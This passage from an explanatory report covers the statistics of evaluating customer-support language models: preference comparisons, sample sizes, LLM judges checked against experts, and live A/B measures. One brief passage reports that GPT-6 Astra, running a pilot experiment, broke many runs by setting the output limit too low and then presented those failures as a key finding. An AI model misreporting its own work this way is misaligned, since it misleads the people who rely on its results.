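Zhao and colleagues compared a model tuned on agents' feedback with its predecessor, the baseline. People preferred the tuned model's reply in 60.12% of pairs and the baseline's in 33.32%, and had no preference in 6.57%. Among pairs where people had a preference, they chose the tuned model's reply 64.3% of the time (60.12 / (60.12 + 33.32)).

The paper does not give the number of pairs. If the percentages are simple shares, there must have been at least 1,819, because no smaller number gives a share that rounds to 33.32%. With about 1,700 decided pairs, the margin of error would be roughly 2 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because each agent probably judged many pairs. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

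The cause of the 64.3% result is less clear. Airbnb had already fine-tuned the baseline on human agents' annotations and preferences, and it made the new version by training that model further on equal parts old and new examples. The comparison also covered the whole system, including the retrained search and ranking models. The result is therefore evidence that newer feedback improved an already tuned system, and a company choosing between a tuned model and a general one can't expect the same result.

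Other measures improved much less. The rate at which agents adopted suggested replies rose by 4.5%. A score for factual accuracy and policy compliance, based on agents' reviews, rose from 0.851 to 0.882. If that score is the share of correct replies, nearly 12% of the new system's replies were still wrong.

#### Training on preferences alone

The difference between a preferred reply and a usable one also affected Airbnb's training. Tuning on the clearer preferences alone made replies more helpful but their citations less accurate. The team fixed this by keeping only examples where the agent had also adopted the reply.

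The adoption filter probably helped because an agent who decides to use a reply judges whether it is good enough for a real customer, while a preference only ranks two drafts. However, Zhao and colleagues report no margins of error for these differences. The gain in helpfulness is also partly circular, because one component of the helpfulness score was a model trained on people's preferences, and a system tuned on preferences had an advantage on it.

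Citation accuracy was low throughout, averaging only 0.137 even with the adoption filter. The score is the number of sources cited by both the model and the human, divided by the number cited by either. For example, if the model cites documents a and b and the human cites a, c and d, the score is 1/4.

### GDPval and its successors

OpenAI's GDPval is a large example of blinded comparison by professionals. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and human graders from the relevant occupations compared the results on a public subset of 220. For each task, they saw the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human professional. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The average comparison took more than an hour, so evaluating one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time.

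Professionals who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. These figures give full credit when two graders make the same choice and half credit when one declares a tie and the other picks a winner. They are not corrected for chance, and two graders choosing at random would score about 50% if wins and losses were about equally common. Agreement was higher for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

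Some GDPval tasks resemble customer support. Brand and Burnham describe one in which a representative of a government agency answers an email about a retirement savings plan. But they note that GDPval's tasks come without a company's general policies and processes. A support company can copy GDPval's design, but a model's GDPval score doesn't measure whether the model follows the company's return policy.

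In the original 2025 GDPval study, graders judged 47.6% of the work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's. GPT-5.5 reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. As scores rise, comparison with a fixed human standard becomes less useful for telling the best models apart. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

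Later versions have mostly replaced the human graders with language models. *GDPval-AA*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, originally used Gemini 3 Pro to compare models' work with other models' work instead of a professional's. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) kept the comparison with professionals but used a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, but with so small a sample the true rate is uncertain, probably between 55% and 84%.

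Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now gives the most weight for office work to another test, AA-Briefcase, which combines a rubric for whether the model completed the task with pairwise comparisons of the quality of its analysis and presentation. A support review needs a similar combination, because a rubric can catch a wrong decision in a reply that reviewers might prefer.

#### How to count ties

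GDPval scores often combine wins and ties, while the 64.3% figure for Airbnb leaves ties out. Including ties can change a score substantially. The GPT-5.2 figures come from Brand and Burnham.

| Comparison | Win | Tie | Loss | Win or tie | Wins among decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb's tuned model against its baseline | 60% | 7% | 33% | 67% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro against professionals | 60% | 14% | 26% | 74% | 70% |
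| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) against professionals | 50% | 21% | 29% | 71% | 63% |

The two versions of GPT-5.2 are 3 points apart if ties count as successes and 10 points apart if only wins do. For a company choosing between them, a tie is a reason to switch if the tuned model is cheaper to run, but a reason to keep the baseline if switching is expensive. A report that gives wins, ties and losses separately lets readers decide how to count ties.

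### How many pairs are enough

The number of pairs needed depends mainly on how small a difference the company wants to detect. Let p be the true share of decided pairs that the better model wins. The usual approximation is:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a winner to 5% when the models are equally good. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a true preference of size p. For a true preference of 60:40, n is (0.98 + 0.412)² / 0.01, or about 194 decided pairs.

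| True preference | Decided pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 70:30 | 47 |
| 65:35 | 85 |
| 60:40 | 194 |
| 55:45 | 783 |

Detecting a 55:45 preference takes four times as long as detecting a 60:40 one. Ties also lengthen the review. With Airbnb's rate of ties, a company would need 208 pairs to get 194 decided ones, or 278 if 30% were ties. At ten minutes a pair, 208 pairs take about 35 hours. Before the review starts, the company should choose the smallest difference that would change its decision, because a 55:45 preference may not be worth 130 hours of experts' time.

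The shop should also fix the number of pairs in advance. If it runs the test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, its chance of declaring a false winner rises from 5% to about 14%.

Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues propose a stricter rule for stopping early. After n pairs, the evaluator subtracts √(−ln δ / 2n) from the leading model's share of wins, where δ is the accepted risk of error, and stops if the result is above 50%. With δ at 0.001, the comparison would stop after 346 pairs if one model kept winning 60% of them. The inequality behind this rule holds only when the number of pairs is fixed beforehand, so checking after every pair makes the real risk higher than δ.

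They also simulated the best way to divide the work. In their easiest setting, where a typical reviewer would choose the better model about 61% of the time, the average number of judgments needed to pick a winner was:

| Reviewers per pair | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | 338 |
| Two, plus a third if they disagree | 461 |
| Five | 722 |
| Seven | 866 |

In the simulation, one reviewer per pair was cheapest because a new pair added more information than a second opinion on the same pair. The simulated reviewers were all fairly capable and made independent mistakes, so the result would not hold for a team whose reviewers all apply the same outdated rule. A company also can't measure agreement between reviewers if only one person judges each pair. A sensible compromise is to have one reviewer for most pairs and two for a random subset.

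### Rare errors

A few hundred pairs may be enough to detect a clear preference but too few to rule out rare critical errors. Suppose reviewers find no critical errors in 300 of the tuned model's replies. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore rules out rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself. At that rate, a model that answers 10,000 customers a month could make 100 critical errors a month.

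This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of replies. To bring it down to 0.1%, reviewers would need about 3,000 replies without a critical error. The calculation also assumes that they catch every error. If they miss 30%, the limit for 300 replies rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

### Reviewing more of the risky cases

Reviewers will find more errors if they concentrate on cases where errors are likely. Suppose the invented shop has 10,000 replies and flags 500 as risky because the customer mentioned a faulty product, a legal claim or a large sum. Reviewers then use stratified sampling, judging 250 randomly drawn replies from the flagged group and 250 from the rest.

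| Invented example | All replies | Reviewed | Failed | Failure rate | Estimated failures in all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 500 | 250 | 50 | 20% | 100 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 250 | 5 | 2% | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 55 | | 290 |

In the sample, 55 of 500 replies failed, or 11%. This figure is misleading because half of the sample came from the risky group, which makes up only 5% of all replies. To estimate the overall rate, the shop has to weight each group by its real share:

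0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%

About two thirds of the estimated failures are in the group that looked safe, so a shop that reviewed only flagged replies would miss most of the failures.

Stratified sampling does not always make the overall estimate more precise. Here the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, slightly worse than the 1.5 points for 500 replies drawn from the whole collection. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the five failures in the unflagged group. But reviewers find about 55 failures to study instead of 14 or 15, and they get a much better estimate for the cases that could do the most harm. If the overall rate matters more, the unflagged group needs a larger share of the reviews.

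To compare two models, the shop should flag cases by the customer's message, before either model answers. If it flagged them by the tuned model's replies, such as those promising a refund, the sample would be geared towards catching that model's likely mistakes and would miss the baseline's. The shop should also weight preferences the same way it weights failure rates.

### Replies from the same conversation

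The calculations so far treat every reply as independent evidence. But replies in one conversation often share an error, as when a model repeats a wrongful refusal.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of replies taken from each conversation, and ρ (rho) is how similar the verdicts within a conversation are, from 0 (no more similar than verdicts from different conversations) to 1 (always the same). If the 300 replies came from 60 conversations with five replies each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the replies give only about as much information as 100 independent ones. A review that found no critical errors would then rule out critical-error rates much above 3%, rather than 1%.

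The simplest solution is to take one reply from each conversation. If the review needs whole conversations, the analysis should count conversations rather than replies. GDPval is similar in that its 1,980 comparisons per model cover only 220 tasks. Repeated attempts and several graders make each task's result more reliable but don't add variety to the tasks.

### Reviewers with different tastes

Pairing the replies removes the effect of a reviewer's strictness, but her taste can still skew the result. Suppose four reviewers at the invented shop each decide 50 pairs. One prefers the tuned model in 40 pairs, and the others prefer it in 28, 26 and 26. The total is 120 of 200, or 60%, which looks like a clear win. Without the first reviewer, it is 80 of 150, or 53%, which could easily be chance.

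The shop should not simply discard the dissenting reviewer's verdicts, since she may have noticed something the others missed. Her reasons may show whether she has. If she keeps citing the correct return window, the others need to look again, but if she keeps writing "sounds more like us", she may just be rewarding the house style. Assigning pairs to reviewers at random and publishing each reviewer's totals reveals such differences. With only one reviewer, the shop could not tell her taste from a real difference between the models.

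### Test cases in the training data

Test cases that leak into the training data give the tuned model an unfair advantage over the baseline, which usually wasn't trained on them. The tuned model may have learned the right answers to those cases without learning how to handle similar ones.

Even a small leak of test cases into training can make a tuned model look better than its baseline when it isn't. Suppose 60 of the invented shop's 300 test cases also appeared in training, and the tuned model wins 90% of those but only half of the other 240. It then wins 174 of the 300 pairs (54 + 120), or 58%. This lead is statistically significant, but it comes entirely from the leaked cases.

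Zhao and colleagues split their data by date, using the earlier 90% for training and the latest 10% for evaluation. A conversation that continues past the cut-off can end up in both sets, so whole conversations should stay together. If near-copies of training cases remain in the evaluation set, the company can report the result with and without them. A lower score without near-copies could mean that the model memorised training cases, but common questions may also simply be easier, and handling them well is a large part of the job.

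Leaks can also happen after training. If engineers read the reviewers' comments, adjust the model and test it on the same 300 cases, the new version will tend to do better on those cases than on new ones. The risk is greatest in a system like Airbnb's, where agents' preferences are used for further training. The company should set aside the test cases before using those preferences, and replace any case it has used for training or adjustment before the next comparison.

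## Language models as judges, checked against experts

An LLM judge is a language model that scores replies in place of a human rater. At ten minutes a pair, experts need about 50 hours to compare two models on 300 messages, while a judge can score every reply a company sends at a small fraction of the cost. Unlike a reference metric, it can use the policy and the customer's record. In the invented refund case, a judge given both could fail Reply A for refusing a member on day 34. But the company can't know how often the judge gets such cases right until experts have judged the same replies.

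### How Nubank built its judges

Gupta and colleagues built five judges for Nubank's card-delivery agent, each of which answers one pass-or-fail question. For example, one checks whether the agent consulted the delivery data, and another checks whether it collected a usable address before sending a replacement card. The three operations analysts labelled between 90 and 888 cases for each question, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

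The team set aside 30% of the cases for a final test and used the rest to improve the judge's written instructions with a program called GEPA. The judge's weights stayed the same. The process had four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, applies the current instructions to a few labelled cases.
2. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, studies the judge's mistakes alongside the analysts' written reasons and proposes new instructions.
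3. GEPA tests the new version, keeps the most promising candidates and repeats the process, about 500 times in all.
4. The team measures the final version on the test cases, which GEPA has not used.

The analysts' reasons can show which rule the instructions lack, whereas a label shows only that a verdict was wrong. The first instructions for the address check, about 12 lines long, led the judge to fail conversations in which the customer didn't need a new card or had just confirmed the address on file. The final version has about 80 lines. It has the judge first establish whether the customer needs a replacement, whether the bank will send a physical card and whether the card is going to the address on file. The judge checks that the agent asked for the full address, including details such as the apartment number, only if the customer needs to give a new one.

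This judge is given only the conversation, which shows whether the agent asked for a postcode but would not show whether a promised delivery date was right. In the refund case, a judge needs the policy and the membership record for the same reason a human reviewer does.

### How accurate the judges were

The table shows how often the judge matched the analysts' majority label on the test cases. Gupta and colleagues give no accuracy for the fifth question, whether the agent fully resolved the problem.

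| Question | Labelled cases | Always choosing the more common label | First instructions | Optimised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement-card failures | 888 | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Address check | 90 | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Delivery-data check | 816 | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51% | 74% | 77% |

Optimisation improved the judges on every question. Before optimisation, the address judge did worse than giving every case the same label, and the delivery-data judge did barely better. Afterwards, the delivery-data judge was still wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

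The address check has the highest accuracy but the weakest evidence. Its test set was 30% of 90 cases, or 27. The judge got 24 right, three more than the 21 it would have got by always choosing the more common label. Its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 96%. The paper reports a margin of error of zero because the judge had the same accuracy in all five runs, but this measures how repeatable the result is on those 27 cases, not how well they represent other conversations.

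Accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the judge makes. About six of the 27 cases had the rarer label. If those were the failures, the judge's three mistakes could be half of the faulty conversations missed, or three good ones wrongly failed with every faulty one caught. So a company should count missed failures and false alarms separately, as it would for a human candidate.

Gupta and colleagues describe a minimum level of human agreement as a condition for trusting a judge, but they don't report how often their three analysts agreed. This makes the 73% for the delivery-data check hard to interpret. The judge would be almost as consistent with the majority as the analysts were if each of them matched it about 75% of the time, but far behind them if they matched it 95% of the time.

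### Agreement among judges

Gupta and colleagues report agreement only between models. They gave seven models the same instructions for the replacement-card question and calculated Cohen's kappa for each pair. With the first instructions, most pairs agreed little more than they would by chance. With the optimised instructions, kappa reached 0.75 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and 0.95 between GPT-5 and o3.

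These figures are evidence that the new instructions are clear, because different models apply them the same way, but they don't show that the instructions are right. On the same question, GPT-4.1-mini matched the analysts in 82% of cases. Since the two labels were about equally common, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.64, well below the best agreement between models. If the instructions leave out a rule, every model that follows them closely will make the same mistake. All seven models came from OpenAI, so they may also have similar weaknesses.

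The results for the first instructions need some caution too. In the agreement analysis, GPT-4.1-mini gave every case the same label, which would make it right about half the time. Yet the accuracy table gives its score on the same question as 78%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Airbnb's two helpfulness scorers

Zhao and colleagues use two automated scorers to estimate whether experts such as support agents would prefer a reply. The first is a small model, Mistral-7B, that Airbnb fine-tuned on people's choices between pairs of replies. It gives each reply a score, and training widens the gap between the preferred reply and the rejected one. In the usual version of this method, replies with scores s₁ and s₂ give the following probability that people prefer the first:

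1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 73%. The second scorer, GPT-4, answers seven yes-or-no prompts based on the company's criteria for helpfulness, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. Airbnb combines the two scorers, each of which agreed with experts about 80% of the time.

If the experts chose between two replies in random order, 80% agreement with them would correspond to a kappa of about 0.6. As at Nubank, the experts' agreement with each other is not reported. Combining the two scorers helps only if they make different mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, the scorers would agree in about 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree much more often, they share many of their mistakes, and combining them gains little. A company can measure how often the scorers agree without new expert labels.

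Scorers with this error rate can still give the better system a higher score. The tuned system's combined score was 0.713, against 0.658 for the baseline, and people also preferred its replies, though one of the scorers was trained on the same kind of preferences.

Airbnb also used a language model alongside human experts to check agents' annotations for consistency. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation above 0.90 between the model's scores and the experts', and therefore average them. The correlation appears to come from only eight pairs of averages, one for each annotation step and timing, which give 0.90. On the preference step, the model's scores were 62.6% and 61.0%, 10 to 12 points below the human scores of 72.3% and 72.8%. The correlation can be high despite this gap because it measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together, even if one rater is consistently harsher.

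### Judges compared with a second expert

Even good reviewers differ, so a fair standard for a judge is how well one expert agrees with another. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to 54 language models. The models and three human annotators scored 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or fully right, using the correct answer as a reference. The annotators had relevant knowledge and passed a pilot.

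The first requirement was a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, which 36 models met. To show why this isn't enough, Han and colleagues describe a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people could be 0.95, but its kappa only 0.45. The second requirement therefore used kappa:

z = (judge's average kappa with the annotators − annotators' average kappa with each other) / σ

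Here σ is the spread of kappa among the human pairs. The study counted 23 models as "human-like" because their z was between −1 and 1, and four as "super-consistent" because theirs was above 1. These 27 models formed the top tier.

σ is an unreliable benchmark because three annotators make only three pairs. The highest-ranked judge counted as super-consistent even though its kappa of 0.813 was only slightly above the human average of 0.801. Han and colleagues say their test can't establish whether such models are more reliable than people or overlook subtleties that people reasonably disagree about. A model's size and reputation didn't reliably predict its rank. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) reached the top tier, but GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5 did not.

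Professional questions are harder to judge than factual ones, and experts agree less about them. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 questions in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 criteria written by a professional. For 101 of the questions, two experts and three candidate judge models marked whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with average kappas of 0.605 and 0.603, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.535. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as the judge because it cost less to run.

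The results were less favourable when the judge had no criteria or correct answer to work from. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4, told to act as an expert, judged the same pairs of answers. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the study is still useful because it compares experts, laypeople and a model judge on the same answers.

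| What the raters judged | What the judge had to work from | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | The correct answer | kappa up to 0.81 | kappa 0.80 |
| Answers on law and finance | Criteria written by experts | kappa up to 0.61 | kappa 0.59 |
| Dietary advice | The question and two answers | 68% | 75% |
| Mental-health advice | The question and two answers | 64% | 72% |

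Laypeople agreed with GPT-4 more often than the experts did. When GPT-4 was not told to act as an expert, laypeople agreed with it in 80% of cases. Telling it to do so raised its agreement with the experts by 4 percentage points and lowered its agreement with laypeople by the same amount. According to Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4 often overlooked harmful or inaccurate advice that the experts flagged. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that gave someone a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to treat detail as clarity, whereas the experts wanted answers that a worried client could take in.

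These results may mean that models apply a standard well when experts have already written it down, but less dependably when they have to supply it themselves. Models newer than GPT-4 probably have more knowledge of diet and mental health, but no general model has the invented shop's return window unless someone provides it. The short answer key that a policy expert writes for each case would help a model judge in much the same way as the criteria in PRBench.

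### Biases in the judge's verdicts

A judge may favour a reply because it comes first or second. To limit this, Han and colleagues had each judge score every answer twice, reversing the order of the answer and the reference the second time, and averaged the two scores. In a pairwise comparison, a company can swap the two replies, run the judge again, and record a tie if it picks a different reply. Swapping doesn't correct for a preference for longer replies, so the company should also compare the judge's choices with experts' on pairs of similar length.

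Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output or that of related models. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it. A high benchmark rank is therefore not enough reason to trust a judge, especially since Hong found that even the two models at the top of Epoch's index did not meet its standard for employees.

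Self-preference can distort a comparison between a fine-tuned model and its baseline in either direction. If the baseline is the same general model as the judge, the judge may favour the baseline's style. A judge trained on agents' preferences, like Airbnb's first scorer, may favour the house style that the fine-tuned model has learned. Using a judge from a different company than the baseline reduces only the first risk.

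Narrow yes-or-no questions leave less room for such preferences than asking which reply is better. The preferences can still affect the answers, though, and a judge's overall agreement with experts may not reveal them. In PRBench, the chosen judge and the highest-scoring models all came from OpenAI. Akyürek and colleagues pooled the grades for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they calculated agreement, so their figures can't show whether the judge was more lenient towards GPT-5.

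Someone should also read a sample of the raw results, because an automated evaluation can fail for reasons unrelated to the replies. In Epoch's October study, Hong and colleagues had models run a pilot experiment. GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

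### What matching a second expert proves

Suppose the invented shop compares two models, X and Y. 10% of X's replies contain a false promise about the refund, as in Reply C, and 5% of Y's replies wrongly refuse a return, as in Reply A. Neither model makes any other mistakes.

The first expert judges every reply correctly, and the second misjudges a random 10%. The LLM judge flags every wrongful refusal but misses every false promise, because nobody gave it the refund timetable. The shop tests the same number of replies from each model.

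| Invented example | First expert (always right) | Second expert | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of model X | 90% | 82% | 100% |
| Pass rate of model Y | 95% | 86% | 95% |
| Agreement with the first expert | | 90% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa with the first expert | | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The judge has higher raw agreement with the first expert than the second expert does, and its kappa is almost as high. But the judge wrongly ranks X above Y, while the second expert ranks them correctly. The second expert's mistakes are random, so they lower both pass rates but still leave Y ranked first, given enough replies. The judge's mistakes all favour X, so testing more replies would only make the shop more confident in the wrong choice. Adding more judges with the same instructions would not help either.

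Studies such as PRBench and *Judge's Verdict* show that a language model judge can agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other, but not that the judge's mistakes are as harmless as the experts'. To check this, a company has to read the cases where its judge and its experts disagree and sort them by type of error and by model. In this example, every disagreement would involve a false promise by model X, and the shop would soon realise that the judge needs the timetable.

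Experts can make systematic mistakes too, for example when they all learned last year's return window. But colleagues can question an expert, and different reviewers often miss different things. A company usually applies a single model judge to every reply, so a gap in the judge's instructions affects the whole evaluation.

A company that uses a separate judge for each question, as Nubank does, can choose to automate only the checks that a judge does well. It might trust a judge to check whether the agent asked for an address, while experts continue to check what the agent said about the delivery.

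### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed the alternative annotator test, a formal way to decide whether a judge can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items. The evaluator leaves out one person at a time and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person agrees more closely with the others.

Suppose three reviewers and a judge score 100 replies at the invented shop, and we compare the first reviewer's scores and the judge's scores with those of the other two reviewers. The first reviewer and the judge match the other two equally well on 80 replies. The judge matches them better on 8, and the first reviewer matches them better on 12. The judge therefore does at least as well as the first reviewer on 88% of replies, and the first reviewer does at least as well as the judge on 92%.

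The test then subtracts an allowance from the reviewer's figure because a judge is cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts. The judge wins this round because 0.88 is higher than 0.72 (0.92 − 0.2) by more than chance would explain. The evaluator repeats the comparison for the other two reviewers, and the judge passes if it wins at least half of the rounds.

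The test is stricter than comparing two averages because it compares the judge with individual reviewers. But the allowance is generous for support replies, where most verdicts are passes. Suppose the reviewers agree on everything and fail 10 of the 100 replies. A judge that passed every reply would match them on the other 90, so it would score 0.90 against the reviewers' 1.00. With an allowance of 0.2, it would pass the test without catching any errors. A company should therefore run the test on a set in which about half the replies are faulty, or use a much smaller allowance. It should also examine critical errors separately.

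### Correcting the judge's pass rate

A judge doesn't have to be as good as an expert to be useful. If experts review a random sample of the replies that it scored, the company can measure how far its pass rate is off and correct for it:

corrected pass rate = judge's rate on all replies + (experts' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the invented shop's judge passes 90% of 10,000 replies. Experts review 300 of them without seeing its verdicts. On these 300, the judge passes 89% and the experts pass 84%, so the judge is too lenient by 5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 90% + (84% − 89%), or 85%.

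The precision of this estimate depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. The individual verdicts might look like this:

| Invented example | Experts pass the reply | Experts fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 246 | 21 |
| Judge fails it | 6 | 27 |

With these figures, the margin of error for the corrected estimate is about 3.4 percentage points either way. The experts' 300 verdicts alone would give an estimate of 84% with a margin of about 4.1 points. The experts would have to review about 450 replies to reach 3.4 points without the judge, so using the judge saves them about 150 reviews.

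If the judge and the experts in this example disagreed on more than about 14% of replies, instead of 9%, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the experts' ratings alone. This method would probably not help with Nubank's delivery-data judge, which was wrong in 27% of test cases. More refined versions avoid making the estimate worse by giving the judge less weight when it is less accurate.

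The correction fixes the average but not the individual verdicts. The experts failed 21 of the 267 replies that the judge passed, or about 8%, so about 700 of the 9,000 replies the judge passed in the full set are probably faulty, and the shop doesn't know which ones. If the shop used the judge to approve replies before sending them, customers would still receive the faulty ones.

The sample also has to include replies that the judge passed. If experts checked only the failures to save time, they would find the six false alarms in this example but none of the 21 missed errors, and they would conclude that the judge was too strict.

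A company comparing two models needs to correct the judge's scores for each model separately. The judge in the earlier example overrated model X by 10 points and got model Y right. Separate corrections would give the true rates, 90% for X and 95% for Y. A single correction based on both models' replies would subtract 5 points from each and leave X ahead, 95% to 90%.

### When to renew the expert labels

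A correction is valid only as long as the judge makes the same mistakes at the same rate. Several changes can invalidate it:

| Change | What experts need to label |
|---|---|
| A new version of the support model | A random sample of its replies |
| A new judge model or new instructions | Nothing, if the old labels are still correct: the new judge can score the same replies |
| A new policy | The cases that the policy affects |
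| A new rubric | The replies already labelled, on any criterion that changed |
| Different customers or questions | A random sample of recent conversations |

Changes to the support model matter most to companies that retrain often. When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new agent wrote longer replies, so it failed more often on conciseness, though less often on the other questions. A correction based on the old agent's replies would not have reflected the new mix of errors. Gupta and colleagues run all their evaluations before they move an agent to a different model. This can show that the agent has got worse, but experts must label the new replies to find out whether the judge has become less accurate on them.

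If a company keeps adjusting a judge's instructions and testing them on the same labelled replies, the judge will gradually fit those replies better than new ones. The old labels are still correct but no longer provide a fair test, so some need replacing.

A policy change affects both the labels and the judge's instructions. When the invented shop extended its return window for members from 30 days to 45, the correct verdict reversed for members' returns between day 31 and day 45, while labels for other returns remained valid. The instructions are easier to overlook. Nubank's optimised address check includes guidance distilled from earlier cases. If the shop's judge had similar guidance to fail any reply that accepts a return after day 30, it could fail Reply B even when given the new policy.

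A company may not notice when a supplier updates the judge model or customers start asking about a new product, so it should have experts label a few random replies every week. A sample this small can detect only large shifts. With the disagreement rate in the example above, 100 new labels would measure the gap between the judge and the experts to within about 6 percentage points. The shop could tell if the judge had gone from 5 points too lenient to 15, but not from 5 to 8.

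## Whether expert verdicts predict results with customers

An expert reviewer can establish that a reply follows the policy, but not what the customer will do after reading it. To find that out, companies run A/B tests, randomly assigning live conversations to one of two models and comparing the results. If expert verdicts reliably predicted those results, a company could choose the better model without exposing customers to the worse one.

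### What companies measure

The table lists the usual measures, each with a way it could mislead the shop in the invented refund case.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead (invented examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score (CSAT) | How satisfied customers say they are after the conversation | The member gives Reply C top marks because she expects her money tomorrow. |
| Transactional Net Promoter Score (tNPS) | How likely customers say they are to recommend the company, right after the conversation | A customer on day 60 gives 0 out of 10 for a correct and polite refusal. |
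| Resolution rate | The share of issues closed without a human agent | The member believes Reply A and gives up, so her issue counts as resolved. |
| Repeat contacts | The share of customers who come back about the same issue within a set time | The shop counts only the first three days and misses a complaint a week after Reply C. |
| Adoption rate | The share of drafts that human agents decide to use | A hurried agent sends Reply C whole. |
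| Edit rate | How much of each draft agents change before sending it | Correcting Reply A takes fewer changes than completing Reply B. |

For tNPS, customers answer on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 (promoters) minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6 (detractors). If 50% are promoters and 20% are detractors, the score is 30. Turning one customer in a hundred from a detractor into a promoter raises the score by 2 points.

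Most of these measures are recorded too early to show that Reply C failed. The member reads that her money will arrive within 24 hours, thanks the model and gives it 5 out of 5. The shop records a satisfied customer and a resolved issue. A week later she still has no refund, and she complains. A count of repeat contacts over 30 days would include her complaint, but it would also include members who only want to know where to find the returns label, and it would leave out those who gave up after Reply A.

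Adoption and edit rates apply when the model drafts replies for human agents. An agent can turn Reply A into the reference reply by replacing "30" with "45" and "cannot" with "can still", which changes two words and adds one. Reply B needs six more words, "Please post them by 14 May". Edit rate therefore ranks Reply A higher, even though it wrongly refuses the customer. The adoption rate depends on how carefully agents read. At Airbnb it rose by 4.5% with the newly tuned system, but it would rise much more if tired agents sent every draft.

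### The trade-off between satisfaction and automation

A company can improve one measure while worsening another, without improving any replies. Passing hard cases to human staff usually raises the model's tNPS, but Gupta and colleagues point out that it lowers the self-service rate, another name for the resolution rate.

Suppose 80% of the invented shop's conversations are easy and 20% are hard. The model resolves 90% of the easy ones with a tNPS of 60, and 40% of the hard ones with a tNPS of −20. The table compares two ways of using it, assuming that customers in both groups are equally likely to answer the survey.

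| Invented example | The model's tNPS | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model attempts every conversation | 44 | 80% |
| The model passes on every hard conversation at once | 60 | 72% |

The model writes the same replies to the easy questions in both rows. A shop that looked only at tNPS would think the model had improved by 16 points, and one that looked only at the resolution rate would think it had got worse. Neither measure shows whether the shop was right to pass on those cases.

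The trade-off also complicates comparisons with human staff. Nubank measures tNPS separately for its AI agents and its human experts. If the human experts mostly receive cases that an AI agent could not handle, their customers start with harder problems and have already waited longer. An AI agent that comes close to the human score may therefore still do much worse than the experts on the same cases.

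### Nubank's live results

Gupta and colleagues report A/B tests for five agents. All figures are in percentage points.

| Agent | Gain in tNPS | Gain in self-service rate | tNPS compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explanation | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

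Satisfaction rose for all five agents, and the self-service rate rose for four. The rate fell slightly for product explanation, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to temporary failures in calls to the language model. All five agents still scored below human experts, by 1 to 24 points.

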